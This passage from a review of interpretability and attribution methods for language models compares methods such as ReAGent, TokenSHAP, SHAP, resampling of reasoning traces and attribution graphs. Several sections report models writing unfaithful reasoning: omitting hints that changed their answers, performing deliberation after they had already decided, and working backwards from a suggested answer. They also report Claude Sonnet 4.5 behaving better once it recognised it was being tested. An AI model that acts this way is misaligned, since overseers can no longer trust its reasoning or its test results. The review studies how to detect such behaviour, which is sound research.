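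Soft-NC measures comprehensiveness and Soft-NS measures sufficiency. Higher is better for both. Zhao and Shan divide a method's result by the result for random scores and report the logarithm, so 0 means the method did no better than random.

They used these measures to compare their own method, ReAGent, with seven others on six GPT and OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. One dataset, LongRA, has prompts with a distracting sentence between two related words. For example, a traveller lands in Japan, has a bad dream about her grandmother and stays in the capital, and the model should continue with "Tokyo". The other datasets were TellMeWhy, with questions about why characters in short stories act as they do, and WikiBio, where the model continues a Wikipedia biography. ReAGent had the best average in 17 of 18 comparisons.

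Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) introduced *Noiser*, which adds random noise to one token's embedding at a time. For each token, it finds the most noise it can add without changing the model's prediction. It then applies the smallest of these amounts to every token in turn and scores each token by how far the probability of the original prediction falls. They tested it on six Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, using the sum of Soft-NC and Soft-NS. Pramanik and colleagues used the same two measures to test HETA on four models, the largest being Llama 3.1 70B.

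| Method introduced | Measure | LongRA | Best rival | WikiBio | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | Soft-NC, average of six models | 5.40 | 1.87 (Integrated Gradients) | 1.98 | 1.91 (LIME) |
| Noiser | Soft-NC plus Soft-NS, average of six models | 5.07 | 3.01 (leave-one-out) | 5.58 | 3.67 (leave-one-out) |
| HETA | Soft-NC, GPT-J | 10.3 | 2.05 (matching of hidden states) | 3.80 | 1.91 (attention rollout) |

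Each new method outperforms every method it is compared with, mostly by a wide margin, but the studies disagree about the older methods. Integrated Gradients does better than gradient times input on all three of ReAGent's datasets but worse on all three of Noiser's. LIME ranks second on WikiBio in the ReAGent study but seventh of ten in the Noiser study. The studies use different models, so both rankings could be right, but in that case neither can be relied on for a third model.

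None of the three studies tested the form of SHAP that removes tokens. The method labelled SHAP in the Noiser study is Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients at random points between the input and a baseline. It scored 0.48 on short factual prompts, 1.95 on LongRA and 1.52 on WikiBio. The last two scores were lower than those of leave-one-out.

Some of the published numbers are also unreliable. In Ghasemi Madani and colleagues' results for LongRA, eight of the ten methods have the same scores, to four decimal places, for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model as for the 9-billion-parameter one. Two different models are unlikely to produce so many identical scores, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

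The problems with HETA's comparison are more serious. In Pramanik and colleagues' results for GPT-J, the rows for five rival methods match, after rounding, the averages over six models that Zhao and Shan had published two years earlier. Four of the five rows appear under a different method's name. For instance, the row for ContextCite has the earlier numbers for gradient times input, and the row for attention rollout has those for LIME. Four of the nine rivals also have exactly the same scores on Phi-3 as on Qwen2.5. HETA may still be a good method, but these results can't establish that it is better than the others.

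### Random scores that win

Soft-NC and Soft-NS themselves also have a flaw. Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that the size of the scores determines how much text the test keeps. Suppose one method scores three words 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another scores them 0.09, 0.06 and 0.03. The two methods agree on the words' relative importance, but the sufficiency test keeps an average of 1.8 words for the first and 0.18 for the second, so the first will look much better.

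The effect was large when Huang and Chan tested Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews. Random scores kept 80 words on average and reached a Soft-NS of 0.132, higher than all six established methods, which kept between 8 and 21 words and reached 0.032 to 0.089. Only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, scored higher than random, at 0.138, and it kept 62 words.

Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen for each method so that the average score equals a fixed number $\pi$ and all methods keep the same expected amount of text. They repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the curve. The table gives averages over five datasets. Value Zeroing zeroes one token's value vectors at a time and measures the effect.

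| Method | Sufficiency, Llama | Sufficiency, Mistral | Comprehensiveness, Llama | Comprehensiveness, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.779 | 0.499 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.768 | 0.507 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.493 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.864 | 0.499 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.463 | 0.766 | 0.516 |
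| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.419 | 0.761 | 0.502 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.919 | 0.520 |

On sufficiency, all the methods now beat random scores, but most are within 0.02 of each other. ReAGent, which performed clearly best in its own study, ranks last among the real methods on both models. The comparison is unfair to ReAGent because Huang and Chan limited it to 32 rounds to save time, while in the original experiments it took between 108 and 364 rounds on average.

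Random scores still beat three of the methods on comprehensiveness for Llama. Grad-ELLM leads on both models, but Huang and Chan tuned the number of layers it uses for each dataset and model, using these same measures. They did not tune the other methods this way.

Another removal test in the same paper ranks the methods in yet another order. It deletes words from the top of the ranking and records how often a classification flips. On SST2, a set of short film-review sentences, attention on Llama gets 0.331, above the 0.287 for random scores. On the corrected comprehensiveness measure, which blanks out embeddings at random instead of deleting words, attention gets 0.296 with the same model and dataset, below the 0.312 for random scores. Whether attention is better or worse than guessing depends on which removal method is used.

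### Planted evidence

Experimenters can check attribution scores directly when the answer depends on a fact they put in the prompt. Each LongRA prompt contains one decisive word, such as "Japan", and a distracting sentence. Zhao and Shan used these prompts to check which words each method ranked highest for the smallest GPT-2 model they tested. ReAGent's top words included the decisive word in 93.0% of cases and avoided the distractor entirely in 71.0%. For plain averaged attention, the figures were 93.6% and 70.7%. Gradient SHAP's top words always included the decisive word but avoided the distractor entirely in only 59.2% of cases.

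ReAGent and averaged attention are about equally good at finding the planted word. On Soft-NC, with the same model and dataset, ReAGent scored 4.01 and attention scored -0.23, slightly worse than random. A method can apparently score much higher on a removal measure without being better at finding the relevant evidence.

Pramanik and colleagues built a larger test of this kind from 2,000 paragraphs. Each joins a passage from a story to one from a science text, followed by a question about the science. GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the words needed for the answer. The measure rescales all of a method's scores to sum to 1, then subtracts the total for the story from the total for the marked words. If the scores are non-negative, as HETA's are, the result can't exceed 1. But the paper reports 4.80 for HETA and 3.60 for ReAGent on GPT-J, so the numbers can't come from the formula it gives.

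Long prompts are a harder test. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, NeurIPS 2025) hid a sentence in unrelated essays. The sentence gave "Yin" as the password to an invented place, "the zone of Hagazin", and the prompt ended by asking for the password. They checked that the model answered correctly, which it could only do by using the hidden sentence. They then measured the hit ratio, the share of the total attribution score that went to the system prompt, the hidden sentence and the question.

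| Method | Mistral-7B, 1,000 tokens | Mistral-7B, 10,000 tokens | DeepSeek-R1 distilled 14B, 1,000 tokens | Same, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for all tokens | 7.2% | 0.7% | 8.2% | 0.8% |
| Gradient size | 10.2% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.4% |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5% | 3.7% | 16.7% | 3.8% |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
| Attention Bias Optimization | 45.3% | 15.4% | 38.9% | 15.4% |

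The last row shows the method the paper introduces. It adds an adjustable bias to the attention each token receives and searches for the biases that make the answer most likely, with a penalty that keeps most of them small.

In a 10,000-token prompt, TokenSHAP gives more than 96% of the credit to text unrelated to the question. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such scores can be actively misleading in long prompts. This is a risk for anyone who adds up scores over a passage, because thousands of tiny errors can outweigh one correct score.

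But the hit ratio makes the decline look worse than it is. The relevant text has about 72 tokens in both Mistral prompts, while the irrelevant text grows from about 930 tokens to more than 9,900. On average, TokenSHAP gives a relevant token 2.4 times the score of an irrelevant one in the 1,000-token prompt and 5.3 times in the 10,000-token prompt, so someone who only looks at the highest-scored tokens might still find the password. The hit ratio also favours methods that push most scores towards zero, as the penalty in Attention Bias Optimization does.

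A second experiment supports this more favourable reading. Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-scored tokens from long prompts and asked Qwen3-14B to answer questions about what remained. Gradient size had done little better than equal scores on the hit ratio, but when they used it to choose which half of the tokens to remove, the model still answered 79.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 80.5% when they removed only a tenth. When they removed half the tokens with equal scores for all, accuracy was 45.5%. At 90% removal, the differences between methods became large, with accuracy of 41.0% for gradient size, 56.0% for AT2 and 65.1% for Attention Bias Optimization. They did not run TokenSHAP in this experiment.

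A third test, which did include TokenSHAP, replaced the highest-scored token of a neutral prompt with the word "negative" and measured how often Mistral's continuation was negative. Because only the top token matters here, a method can do well even if it distributes its scores badly. The continuation was negative 53.6% of the time without the replacement, 80.2% with TokenSHAP and 69.3% with AT2, although AT2 had the higher hit ratio for every model and prompt length when the answer was a single token.

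### Asking the model which parts mattered

Researchers can also ask a language model which parts of the prompt its answer depended on, which takes one extra reply and works with any chat model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues numbered the parts of each news article and asked the model that had summarized it to rank them by importance. They compared this self-explanation with the MExGen methods on IBM's Granite-3.3-8B and on DeepSeek-V3. The table again gives areas under the perturbation curve.

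| Dataset | Model | Measure of change | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | Self-explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | Granite-3.3 | Log-probability | 18.9 | 19.0 | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| XSUM | Granite-3.3 | BARTScore | 15.4 | 14.4 | 14.2 | 12.4 |
| XSUM | DeepSeek-V3 | BARTScore | 12.7 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Granite-3.3 | Log-probability | 17.3 | 17.4 | 16.9 | 7.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Granite-3.3 | BARTScore | 11.9 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
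| CNN/Daily Mail | DeepSeek-V3 | BARTScore | 14.1 | 14.0 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

When faithfulness is measured with log-probabilities, the attribution methods score about twice as high as Granite's own ranking. The gap is much smaller with BARTScore, which compares only the texts, and for DeepSeek-V3 on CNN/Daily Mail the model's own ranking ties with leave-one-out. The attribution methods also had an advantage because they computed their scores with the same measure as the test. For someone who has only the text of a large model's replies, asking the model for its own ranking may therefore work nearly as well as running dozens of altered prompts.

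Self-explanations did worse in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, which also introduced Ellmer. Three models scored the importance of fields or words in two database records while deciding whether the records matched. The experiments covered ten datasets and three prompt styles: a plain instruction, one with worked examples and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

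The scores changed with the prompt, even at a temperature of 0. The study measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between two prompt styles was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. Word scores were also often inconsistent with field scores. When the researchers ranked the fields by their average word score, the order often had almost no correlation with the one from the model's direct scores for the fields.

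Another check compared the scores with the models' own counterfactuals, which are edits meant to reverse the decision. On average, no more than 5% of the words changed in a model's counterfactuals were among its highest-scored words. For whole fields, the overlap ranged from 1% to 45%, depending on the model and prompt. Some mismatch is legitimate, since the easiest way to reverse a decision may not involve the words that mattered most for it. But an overlap close to zero is hard to explain if the scores and counterfactuals describe the same decision process.

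The study concludes that conventional attribution methods are significantly more trustworthy than self-explanations. Its faithfulness test removed the highest-scored features and measured how quickly the accuracy of the match decisions fell. This result applies to yes-or-no decisions and may not carry over to summaries or conversations. The self-explanations also became much less faithful on an artificial dataset whose records had more than 100 fields each, which is relevant to long prompts.

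### Text the model has never seen

The main objection to removal tests is that they give the model inputs unlike any it saw in training. If we delete "France" from our example, the input becomes "The capital of is". The probability of "Paris" falls because the country is missing, but perhaps also because the sentence no longer makes sense. Deleting "of" could have a similar effect even if the word contributes nothing to the answer. An attribution method that deletes words would then give "of" a high score, and a test that deletes words would confirm that score, because both would be measuring the effect of breaking the sentence.

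Removal tests also favour methods that work by removal. A part's leave-one-out score is, by definition, the height of the perturbation curve when that part is removed first. With the same parts and the same measure of change, no other method can score higher than leave-one-out on the first step. Huang and Chan make a similar point about Value Zeroing, which in theory sets the upper limit for deletion tests that measure changes in probability. Gradients and self-explanations lack this advantage. The comparison between MExGen and Partition SHAP is less affected by this bias because all four methods remove text.

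Soft-NC and Soft-NS were meant to reduce the problem by blanking out embeddings at random. But a vector of zeros doesn't correspond to a word either, and Huang and Chan acknowledge that their corrected version still gives the model inputs that differ from natural text. Noiser alters the input less, keeping its noise below the level at which the prediction changes, but Ghasemi Madani and colleagues evaluated it with the same blanking of embeddings as the other studies.

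Retraining on the altered inputs avoids testing a model on a kind of input it has never seen. In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the highest-scored pixels from every image in a training set, training a new classifier on the result and measuring how much accuracy fell. But each attribution method and each share of removed pixels needs its own training run, so comparing six methods at five removal levels takes 30 runs, which is infeasible with a large language model.

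A variant that needs less computation is to fine-tune the model once to accept blanks in its input, as Vafa and colleagues did in 2021. Zhao and Shan object that this still takes too much computation for large models, and they reproduced it only on GPT-2 with 354 million parameters. They also point out that the explanation may then describe the fine-tuned model instead of the original. Customers of a hosted model usually can't fine-tune it this way.

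Natural replacement leaves the model unchanged and replaces removed words with plausible ones, as ReAGent does using RoBERTa's predictions. Zhao and Shan tested whether this helps by running ReAGent with random words from the vocabulary instead. The random words gave higher Soft-NC scores on all six models and higher Soft-NS scores on four. RoBERTa's words mainly saved time, since the random words took more than 3,000 rounds on average for every model. But Soft-NC and Soft-NS themselves blank out embeddings, so they are poor measures of whether natural text gives better explanations.

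Natural replacements are difficult to produce for long prompts. RoBERTa accepts at most 512 tokens, and a larger model that could rewrite whole passages would add computation for every altered prompt. Fluent replacements also introduce new facts, as "Seattle" did for "Palm Coast", which also affect the result. Deleting whole sentences is simpler and usually leaves grammatical text, so the objection applies less to sentence-level scores, though deletion may remove the name that a later "she" refers to.

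## Interpretability methods used instead

Someone investigating a bad reply may want to know whether one sentence in the prompt causes the problem, or what the model computed before it answered, rather than a score for every part of the prompt. The table lists methods that address these questions more directly than input-token attribution does. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text.

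| Method | Question | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt editing | Does this change to the prompt change the output? | Reply text |
| Reading the reasoning trace | What steps did the model write before its answer? | The trace |
| Resampling the trace | Which of those steps changed the answer? | A way to continue the trace from any point |
| Source citation | Which document supports this statement? | The reply and the documents |
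| Probes | Do the activations contain this information? | Activations |
| Activation patching | Do these activations affect the output? | A way to change activations |
| Sparse autoencoders | Which concepts are active in the model? | Activations and a trained autoencoder |
| Attribution graphs | Through which internal steps did the model reach this token? | Model weights and a trained replacement model |

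### Editing the prompt

If we suspect that a sentence in the prompt causes a behaviour, we can change the sentence, run the model many times with each version and compare how often the behaviour occurs. Suppose a chatbot wrongly promises a refund in 30 of 100 replies, but in only 12 of 100 after a developer deletes one sentence from its instructions. The difference of 18 percentage points has a standard error of about 6 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. This test works with any model that returns text.

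This is leave-one-out with a single edit, except that the developer chooses the edit and the outcome to count. The result describes how the model tends to behave, but doesn't explain why it wrote a particular reply.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) edited prompts on a larger scale. Twelve open-weight reasoning models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 of the 35,856 runs with hints (29%).

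Prompt edits can also test explanations from other methods. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, suggests that if researchers understand why a model behaves deceptively, they should be able to find a minimal change to the prompt that stops the deception.

The main weakness of prompt editing is that it tests only the edits someone thinks of. In a 10,000-token prompt, attribution scores could help someone choose what to edit first. A single edit, like leave-one-out, can miss the effect of a fact that appears more than once in the prompt. Even a clear result doesn't show how the model used the words.

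### Reading the reasoning trace

A reasoning trace can contain information that scores for prompt tokens cannot show, such as the intermediate result "7 apples" in the apple problem, which appears nowhere in the prompt. Reading the trace also takes no extra runs of the model. But a trace explains an answer only if it faithfully reflects what determined the answer.

Hint experiments test one aspect of this by checking whether a trace mentions a hint that changed the answer, as a faithful trace should. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In Young's own tests, the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across all models, it was 53.9% for hints that exploit sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with people.

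These rates depend on how one decides whether a hint was acknowledged, and on whether one reads the trace or the final answer. Young applied three procedures to the same 10,276 cases, and the highest and lowest rates differed by 12.9 percentage points. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the traces but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Some providers show only a paraphrase of the trace (*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, 2026), so their customers can't check what the paraphrase leaves out.

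Sometimes the trace doesn't contain the reasoning at all. The same study examined 697 traces in which models gave a wrong answer to a counting task. In 434 of them, the written steps did not lead to that answer. In some traces the model described counting without doing any, and in others it confirmed a number that had appeared before the counting began.

Other researchers compare reasoning traces with activations. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used internal signals to estimate when nine models had settled on an answer, and checked when that answer appeared in the trace. The estimates and the traces matched on only 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches, the model had already settled on its answer but kept writing text that looked like deliberation.

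How well a reasoning trace reflects the model's actual reasoning seems to depend on the question's difficulty. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that on MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test, researchers could often read the final answer from the model's activations well before it appeared in the trace. The written reasoning was more often genuine on the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Traces may be more informative when a model needs the written steps to reach its answer.

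*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which classifiers used a model's activations to predict, before it had written any reasoning, whether it would use a hint. The classifiers predicted this as well as a second language model that read the whole reasoning trace.

Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning traces can help people monitor a model even if they don't mirror its computation exactly. A plan to cheat in a trace is good evidence of a problem, but the absence of such a plan is only weak evidence that there is no problem.

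### Finding the sentences that matter in a trace

A trace can be hundreds of sentences long, and reading it doesn't show which of them affected the answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure this by resampling. To test sentence $S_i$, they let the model continue the trace 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it, and compare the final answers. When the model continues from just before, it writes a new sentence $T_i$ in place of $S_i$. If $T_i$ means much the same as $S_i$, the comparison shows little, so they keep only the continuations in which the meaning differs:

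$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\bigr].$$

Here $A$ is the final answer after the original sentence, $A'$ is the final answer after a different one, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which HETA also uses. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives the correct one 80% of the time after the original sentence but 30% of the time after a different one. The original sentence's importance is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2) = 0.58. A sentence that makes no difference to the answer probabilities scores 0.

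Bogdan and colleagues applied this to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They used one correct and one incorrect trace for each of ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier", had more influence than sentences that recalled facts or carried out calculations.

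An older method, which interrupts the trace after each sentence and forces the model to answer at once, instead ranks calculations as most important. But a calculation often follows almost inevitably from an earlier plan. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. At first it was heading towards an answer of 20, counting four binary digits for each of the five sixes. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 becomes 110, which has only three digits. In sentence 13 the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and its continuations from there were correct much more often. Forcing an immediate answer misses the importance of this sentence, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

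Resampling takes a lot of computation. The traces had 144 sentences on average, so resampling every sentence of one trace takes about 14,400 continuations, or 100 per sentence. Like leave-one-out, it can also miss redundant steps, a limitation that Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge.

They also tried two measures based on attention, which take less computation. One measures how strongly later sentences attend to a given sentence, using the heads that focus most sharply on particular sentences. The other blocks all attention to a sentence and measures the effect on each later one. The first measure's average rank correlation with the resampling results was only 0.22, and the second's was only 0.20. Bogdan and colleagues consider the 0.20 substantial, because resampling is noisy and measures partly different effects from blocking attention. Still, with correlations this low, the methods will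 often identify different sentences as the most important.

### Citing sources

When a system answers from retrieved documents, a citation lets users check a statement. The citation can be useful even if the model knew the fact from training and ignored the document. A citation is meant to show which source supports a statement. ContextCite distinguishes this from showing what caused the model to write it.

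*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to find sources for a model's answer. The model can write the citations itself, developers can train or modify it to answer from retrieved text, or a separate program can look for evidence after the model has answered. Citations that the model writes are often unreliable on specialized topics. For example, Gravel and colleagues (2023) reported that ChatGPT gave fabricated references for medical questions.

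TokenShapley is a program of the last type. It finds evidence for individual words, such as a year or a name, in four steps:

1. For every token in the documents, store the token together with an embedding of the text that precedes it.
2. For a token in the reply, compute an embedding of the question and the reply up to that point.
3. Find the stored embeddings closest to it.
4. Treat the corresponding document tokens as players. In the version Xiao and colleagues tested, a coalition is worth 1 if its closest member is the same token as the one in the reply, and 0 otherwise.

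Suppose the reply contains "1969" and the three closest document tokens are, in order, "1969", "1972" and another "1969". Their Shapley values are 5/6, -1/6 and 1/3, which sum to 1. The program can compute such values exactly and quickly because the game has a simple structure.

But this game doesn't involve the language model. The nearest-neighbour search determines each coalition's value, so the scores show which passages resemble the reply, not which ones the model used. The method also relies on exact matches. In the apple problem, the "7" in the reply matches neither the "3" nor the "4" in the prompt.

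The table compares TokenShapley with ContextCite and with a method that matches tokens by the similarity of the model's internal representations. The first three tests use human labels of the supporting text. The last test measures how much the reply's log-probability falls when the highest-scored sentences are removed.

| Test | TokenShapley | ContextCite, 64 runs | Internal similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
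| QuoteSum, Llama-3, accuracy | 92.5% | Not tested | 83.9% |
| Verifiability-Granular, Llama-3, accuracy | 82.2% | Not tested | 70.8% |
| Natural Questions, F1 (combines precision and recall) | 0.417 | 0.405 | 0.178 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Llama-3, drop in log-probability | 1.01 | 1.38 | 0.72 |

TokenShapley agrees best with human labels, though ContextCite with 256 runs nearly matches it on Natural Questions, scoring 0.412. ContextCite does better on the test of what affects the model. Xiao and colleagues point out that this test is close to what ContextCite optimizes, but the result is also consistent with the difference between finding similar text and measuring influence.

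Xiao and colleagues report that TokenShapley improves accuracy by 11 to 23% on QuoteSum and Verifiability-Granular, but this comparison relies on their own reruns of the internal-similarity method. That method's developers had published higher figures for two other models, Mistral and Yi. Compared with those figures, TokenShapley's advantage is only about 2 percentage points on QuoteSum and 7 on Verifiability-Granular.

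### Probes, patching and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. For example, to build one for deception, researchers collect activations from deceptive and honest replies and train the classifier to tell them apart. A trained probe takes very little computation to run, so it can monitor every reply. But it may detect information in the activations that the model never uses.

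Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. We could run a model on "The capital of Italy is", save its activations for "Italy" at one layer, and substitute them for those of "France" while the model processes "The capital of France is". If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", the model uses those activations to determine which country the question is about. If the answer stays the same, the result is harder to interpret. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists self-repair, in which other parts of the network compensate for a change, as a reason such experiments don't give clean results.

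Researchers can also steer a model by adding a vector to its activations or subtracting one. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that its rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. Attribution scores for the words in the test prompts might have helped to show how the model recognized the tests, but they could not have removed the effect of that recognition on its behaviour.

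Unlike probes and steering vectors, sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to choose a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to represent each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large collection, and to reconstruct the activations from those features. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. DeepMind's team credits sparse autoencoders with unexpected discoveries, such as features that represent whether a model knows facts about a person or thing.

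Sparse autoencoders did worse on tasks with a clear goal. The team had expected classifiers built on their features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing specific knowledge from a model. They did not beat the steering vector for Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though researchers had derived that vector from a single pair of prompts. The team has since given sparse autoencoders lower priority.

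### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". An input attribution method could give high scores to "capital", "state" and "Dallas", but it could not score "Texas" because the word isn't in the prompt.

Two models could find the capital of the state containing Dallas in different ways. One works out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalls the capital of Texas. The other has memorized a list that pairs each city directly with a state capital. If the two models return the same probabilities for every altered prompt, SHAP gives them identical scores because it uses only those probabilities. Editing the prompt doesn't distinguish them either, since both models answer "Sacramento" if we replace "Dallas" with "Oakland".

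Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, investigated the real model with an attribution graph. Its nodes are input tokens, internal features and possible output tokens, and its edges show how strongly one node contributes to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build such a graph in four steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a network related to a sparse autoencoder. It replaces the model's feed-forward layers with features that people can often interpret.
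2. For the prompt in question, keep the attention weights from the original model and add correction terms, so that the replacement gives exactly the same output.
3. Calculate the contribution of each node to later ones.
4. Remove the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output.

The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the derivative of the input to $t$ with respect to that activation, with the attention weights held fixed. This is gradient times input, with internal features in place of token embeddings. If a "Texas" feature has activation 2 and weight 1.5, it contributes 3 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". The contributions to a feature sum to its total input.

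Like other attribution methods, attribution graphs score the input tokens, but they also score the steps between input and output. The open-source program *circuit-tracer* computes the direct effect of each input token and active feature on the other features and on the output.

In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, and "capital" activates features that promote the name of a capital. Together these promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph by changing features in the original model:

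- When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals.
- When they suppressed the features that promote a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.
- When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from the Oakland prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

In the last experiment, replacing "Texas" led the model to Sacramento, which should not have happened if the model had relied only on a memorized link between Dallas and Austin. Input scores can't provide this evidence. The graph also contained direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model may have used both the direct link and the route through Texas.

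Researchers can also use such graphs to check a reasoning trace. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a result that involved the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, and told it that someone had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote what looked like a calculation and gave the cosine as 0.8. According to the graph, it had worked backwards from the suggested result, dividing 4 by 5 because the next step was to multiply by 5. When the researchers edited the prompt to suggest other results, the model's written reasoning led to those instead.

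### Limits of looking inside

The Dallas example is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests on a small 18-layer model, the replacement model without correction terms predicted the same next token as the original only half the time. The correction terms close this gap, but nobody can interpret them. Because the method holds attention weights fixed, it also doesn't explain why the model attended to one word instead of another. In the cosine example, the graph shows how the model used the suggested result, but not why the model attended to that result.

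Graphs also take a lot of work to read. After the last step, a graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, all to explain a single output token. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* reports that annotating activations from the Dallas prompt by hand took one developer several days.

A graph may also misrepresent the model's steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model with known internal steps to show that a cross-layer transcoder can represent a chain of steps as a sum of direct connections. The output stays the same, and the usual training penalty for activating many features can encourage this change. The direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" might therefore come from the transcoder rather than Claude. The route through "Texas" has better support, because replacing the "Texas" features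 changed Claude's answer.

Newer methods try to make the results easier to read. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description.

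Anthropic used this method before it released Claude Opus 4.6. An early version had replied in Russian to an English message that mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", so that word alone had not caused the switch. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led researchers to faulty training data that paired translated English prompts with untranslated replies in other languages.

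The descriptions sometimes include details that aren't in the text, such as a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and steered the model accordingly, the steering worked only about half the time. They therefore look for themes that recur across several descriptions and check them with other methods. On a benchmark for finding the cause of a model's misbehaviour, AI agents that used the descriptions did better than agents without them.

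Wang, He and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to reasoning traces in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. They turn the computation behind each token into words and train a classifier on these descriptions to find where the written reasoning becomes unfaithful.

Despite this progress, some leading researchers have lowered their expectations. DeepMind's team says it is disappointed with attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks and now recommends starting with simple methods such as prompting, steering, probes and reading the trace. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that choosing projects for their near-term impact steers researchers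 away from important discoveries.

In *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, Christoph Molnar, who has written a textbook on interpretable machine learning, argues instead that mechanistic interpretability has produced little beyond some promising early results, especially for people who use language models, and that input attribution remains feasible. It works without access to the weights, and users can adapt it by choosing which parts of the text to treat as players and what to replace them with. He used a similar strategy to win an interpretability competition on forecasting water supply, though with tabular data.

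Molnar is right that customers of a hosted model usually can't read its activations, so they can't use probes, patching or attribution graphs. The Anthropic examples show that these methods can help a developer who has the weights. Customers without the weights can still edit prompts and check citations, often with fewer model calls than SHAP needs. Molnar shows that people can compute input scores for generated text, but he gives no example in which the scores solved a user's problem.

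## User studies and records of use

Some user studies show participants an explanation and ask them to rate it. Others give participants a task, such as predicting the model's next answer, and measure whether the explanation improves their results. Ratings are easier to collect, but people can rate an explanation highly even if it doesn't help them do the task.

### Ratings of highlighted articles and code

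For their user study of MExGen, Monteiro Paes and colleagues recruited 96 machine-learning practitioners at one large technology company and analysed the answers of 88. The participants read news articles and one-sentence summaries by DistilBART. An online survey then showed them pairs of highlighted copies of an article, with stronger colours for higher scores. For each pair, they chose which copy better explained how the model had produced the summary and which they preferred.

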